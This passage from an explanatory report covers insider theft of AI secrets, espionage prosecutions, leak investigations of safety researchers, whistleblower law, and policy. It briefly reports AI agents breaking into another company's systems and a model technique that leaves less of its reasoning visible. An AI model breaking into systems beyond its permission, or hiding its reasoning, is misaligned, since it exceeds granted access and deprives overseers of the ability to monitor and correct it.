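The nuclear cases suggest that stolen designs are often not enough to build a weapon. Libya had designs and parts but too few skilled people to use them. Similarly, a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry out a training recipe can do little with it except sell it to someone who has them. Hiring a person who has already used the method may be quicker than working from documents, as it was for weapons programmes.

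A written copy of an AI method conveys more than a copy of a centrifuge design. Code contains the exact instructions, and the recipient can test it on a small model within hours or days, whereas Iran discovered its assembly mistakes only when centrifuges broke. The recipient of stolen code may still need to adapt it to different chips and much larger models, where a training run can fail for reasons that are not apparent from the code. Tacit knowledge probably matters most at that stage.

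Skilled AI researchers are also far easier to find than nuclear weapons designers, who were few and worked in closed laboratories. AI researchers publish papers and move between companies. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported in 2024 that, by some measures, China produces almost half of the best ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek, partly by developing better methods, has used much less computing power to build models that rivalled leading American ones on several tests. A company like that already has most of the practical skill needed to use stolen training methods.

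The need for tacit knowledge therefore gives AI developers little protection from their strongest competitors. It is a greater obstacle to a group with money but no experienced researchers, though such a group would have more use for stolen weights than for a training method.

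## Prosecution, false accusations and whistleblowers

A company that finds its files in an engineer's personal account can usually prove that he copied them. It is much harder to prove why he copied them, and under American law, which crime he has committed depends on his reason.

### Two crimes with different intent

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Both cover information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The maximum penalties below come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

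| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it |
| What prosecutors must prove about intent | He meant someone else to profit, and meant or knew that the owner would be harmed | He meant or knew that the act would benefit that government |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
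| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

Both offences include attempts, so prosecutors don't have to show that a secret reached anyone. For economic espionage, they also don't have to show that a government asked for the secret, but intending to help a private foreign company, even one in China, is not enough.

Prosecutors sometimes have plenty of evidence of such an intention. In 2009, Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, became the first person convicted of economic espionage at trial. Chinese officials had sent him lists of technical questions, and he had kept letters about his work for them. He was sentenced to more than 15 years in prison.

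### Why the judge acquitted Ding of espionage

Prosecutors had no such instructions to show in the case of Linwei Ding, whose copying Google discovered after learning of his presentation in Beijing. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of espionage and seven of theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand.

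Chhabria ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Much of the evidence that he wished to help China came from after that period. Mint quotes a document he circulated in November 2023, in which his start-up promised a computing platform "suited to China's national conditions". He had finished the main series of uploads by the time he applied to a government-backed talent programme later that year. His later statements could suggest what he had been thinking earlier, but he might also have copied the files to advance his career and looked for government support afterwards.

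Prosecutors asked for Ding to serve nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). They had argued at trial that he copied the files to help Chinese interests and used the badge scans to hide his absence. Ding replied that the proposed sentence rested on speculative evidence, and asked for three months of home confinement. His lawyers said that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that his start-up was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. They also argued that the publicity and the loss of his career would deter others.

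In September, Chhabria sentenced him to just under a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort" and said a sentence of six months or less would not reflect how serious they were.

The sentence is about a tenth of the ten years a Taiwanese court gave Chen Li-ming for obtaining TSMC's secrets. The two countries' laws differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which man did more harm. But it suggests that an American developer cannot rely on the fear of a long prison sentence to deter staff, particularly when there is no proof that a foreign government was involved. Prosecutors can sometimes use a different law, as they did when they charged Alfozan over the hidden recorder.

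### Wen Ho Lee and the wrong suspicion

Google's logs showed that Ding had copied its files. At Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, investigators started with a suspected leak and then looked for a culprit. In 1995 the CIA obtained a Chinese document describing features of the W-88, an American warhead. The Department of Energy investigated and identified a suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who wrote weapons software at the laboratory.

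Lee had access to relevant information and had visited China, but many other people had access too. A later Justice Department review, led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows, criticised the inquiry for settling on him too early and giving the FBI the impression that it need not look for other suspects. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said Lee's ethnicity had been a major factor. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department intelligence chief who had pressed for the inquiry, denied this.

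The polygraph was as unhelpful as it had been with Aldrich Ames. Examiners passed Lee in December 1998, but the FBI later disputed their reading of the charts. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, two days after the New York Times reported the suspected theft of the warhead design.

Investigators then found that Lee had copied large amounts of weapons software onto an unsecured computer network and portable tapes. Several tapes were missing, and he said he had thrown them away. This was a serious security breach, but not the leak they had been investigating. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, none of which accused him of passing secrets to China.

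Lee spent about nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. The case weakened when an FBI agent admitted giving incorrect testimony at a bail hearing. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge, James Parker, released him and apologised for how the government had held him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him more than $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him to the press.

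The mistake also harmed the search for a spy because, if somebody did give the warhead data to China, that person benefited from the years the FBI spent on Lee. Asian American academic groups called on scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories, which needed to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Its prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding from their universities and the American agencies that paid for their research, and the cases had very different outcomes. Failing to disclose a second job may be dishonest, but it is not a leak of secret knowledge.

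| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aircraft engine secrets | Convicted in 2021 and sentenced to 20 years |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about Chinese funding, and tax offences | Convicted in 2021; six months of house arrest |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding a Chinese university post | The jury could not agree; a judge acquitted him in 2021 |
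| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hiding Chinese ties in a grant application | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2022, a year after his arrest |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a Chinese university post | A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022; judges had overturned all four by 2024 |

Xu's case shows that the threat was real. He invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China and then asked him for confidential data, but the company and the FBI were already working together to catch Xu. But in Hu's case, an FBI agent admitted at trial to using false information to investigate Hu. Hu's university had dismissed him but later reinstated him.

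In December 2021 MIT Technology Review analysed 77 cases it had linked to the initiative. Of the 148 people charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the 148 had been convicted. Many of the others were outside the United States and could not be tried, so the low conviction rate does not mean that the rest were innocent. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

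The initiative also affected scientists whom nobody had accused. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The survey cannot isolate the effect of the prosecutions, because it took place during the pandemic, when hostility towards Asian Americans had risen for other reasons. The most worried scientists may also have been more likely to respond. Still, the results show widespread fear among people whom American laboratories wanted to keep.

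The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said a review had found no racial bias in its decisions but acknowledged that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias. The department continued to prosecute people accused of spying for China and charged Ding two years later.

### Should employers screen by nationality?

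Supporters of screening by nationality argue that some governments concentrate on recruiting their own citizens abroad. A government can appeal to a scientist's patriotism, offer him a career at home or threaten his relatives. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work. If people from one country are more likely to leak, an employer with few investigators could catch more leakers by checking those people first.

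A calculation shows how much this might help. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's 5,000 employees come from such a country and that they are five times as likely to leak as their colleagues. (The figures are invented.) One in 1,000 of them leaks, compared with one in 5,000 of the others. On average the company has

1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 leaker in the first group, and 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.8 in the second.

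Even with this large difference, 999 of the 1,000 people under suspicion are innocent. A company that screened only these people would leave 44% of its leakers unscreened. Such a rule would not have covered Ames or Toebbe, both American citizens selling their own country's secrets. Recruiters could also respond by approaching people the company did not screen.

Screening by nationality would have covered Ding, who is a Chinese national. But his undisclosed second job and his uploads were much more specific reasons to investigate him, and they would have been equally suspicious in anyone else. An employer can require all staff with access to model weights to report outside work, foreign contacts and offers of money, and still take account of a real connection to a foreign government.

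American law generally bars companies from rejecting people because of their nationality. Export rules can require a licence before a company shares certain technology with a foreign employee, but the requirement depends on what the employee will learn and does not justify treating everyone from his country as a suspect.

### When a leak investigation reaches people who report dangers

A leak investigation usually starts with a list of people who had access to the secret, knew the suspected recipient or had a reason to disclose it. Employees who report dangers often meet all three conditions. They study the risky system, talk to outside experts and may have complained to management. All of this would be true whether or not they had leaked anything. An employer can also use a minor breach of the rules as a pretext for silencing a critic. A Dutch authority found it plausible that this happened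 in Veerman's case.

The dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI looked for the source. Its security team called in three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to the Hindustan Times.

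Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, of being the leaker and wanted to see the three researchers' messages to him. Some of the three had set these messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The researchers say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the reasons each remembers hearing. OpenAI had let METR investigate how its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

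| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

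OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it had found more in its investigation than the researchers describe in their open letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman said the use of Signal, an app the company had not approved, was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

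OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders cannot check its account. They cannot fully check the researchers' account either, because some of the messages no longer exist. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of guilt, since Korbak says they are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. Greenblatt and the three researchers all deny leaking the design. The published evidence does not establish that any of them leaked it, or that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for their views.

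Even justified dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking up if they don't know what the offence was. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible, since his contact with METR was part of his job. Frightened employees may also stop reporting weak security or a colleague's suspicious behaviour, which would make real leaks harder to find.

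A company can reduce this risk by giving staff who work with outside evaluators a written list of what they may share and an approved channel that keeps a record. If it suspects a leak, someone independent of the managers the employee has criticised can review the evidence. The employee can then answer a specific accusation without the company having to publish the secret.

### What the law protects

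Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Whether the law protects employees depends on what they report and to whom. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets someone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect an employee who gives the same secret to a journalist or a safety nonprofit.

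Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude that if an employee had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government, it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected them. The main federal whistleblower law covers government staff, while private-sector protections usually apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law.

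California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by protecting employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they have good reason to believe their company's work poses a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high, though the law also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

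SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It might therefore protect an OpenAI researcher for warning managers about a dangerous model design, but not for sending the design to Greenblatt. If OpenAI fired the researcher and the researcher could show that the warning contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway.

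The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reported substantial dangers to the public, even if no law had been broken. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, such as an engineer's warning that too many colleagues could copy a model's weights.

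Contracts can silence people whom the law would protect. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from warning the public.

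### What governments ask of developers

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". They must follow the plan they publish, but the law does not set a minimum level of security or mention training secrets. They must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that caught an employee selling its weights might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

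The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must include "insider threats" among the dangers their security is meant to address. The code's measures for the most capable models include background checks on staff who could gain access to unreleased weights, and training in recognising and reporting insider threats. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for these models, and following the code is one way to demonstrate it. Anthropic has signed the code, although its ASL-3 standard does not aim to protect against sophisticated insiders. The standard is compatible with the code only if regulators accept protection against less sophisticated insiders as adequate.

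The American government mostly offers developers help. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites them to give the government early access to powerful models. It mentions "insider-risk" once, among the protections that should apply to this access. The order therefore addresses the risk of leaks by those who receive a model from its developer, but does not require the developer to control its own staff.

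Three days later, a presidential memorandum told security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. According to the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), these may include "assisting with personnel vetting". This could help because a private employer cannot search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has worked for a foreign service. But applicants would have reason to ask for details after the Lee case and the China Initiative, and the memorandum does not specify which staff the agencies would check, what they could tell the employer or how someone could challenge a mistake.

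The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The terms quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* cover what models can do and whether they break into computer systems, but do not mention theft by employees.

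The companies promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They could cover insider risk in these standards, since access limits and activity logs can help control both staff and AI agents. But the controls were announced as a way to monitor models, so a company could probably meet the standards without improving its defences against its own staff. The accord may even increase the number of insiders, because outside auditors will need access to some of the systems they assess.

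Congress could also replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), federal rules would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The federal text would then determine whether developers still have to explain how they protect weights from their own staff.
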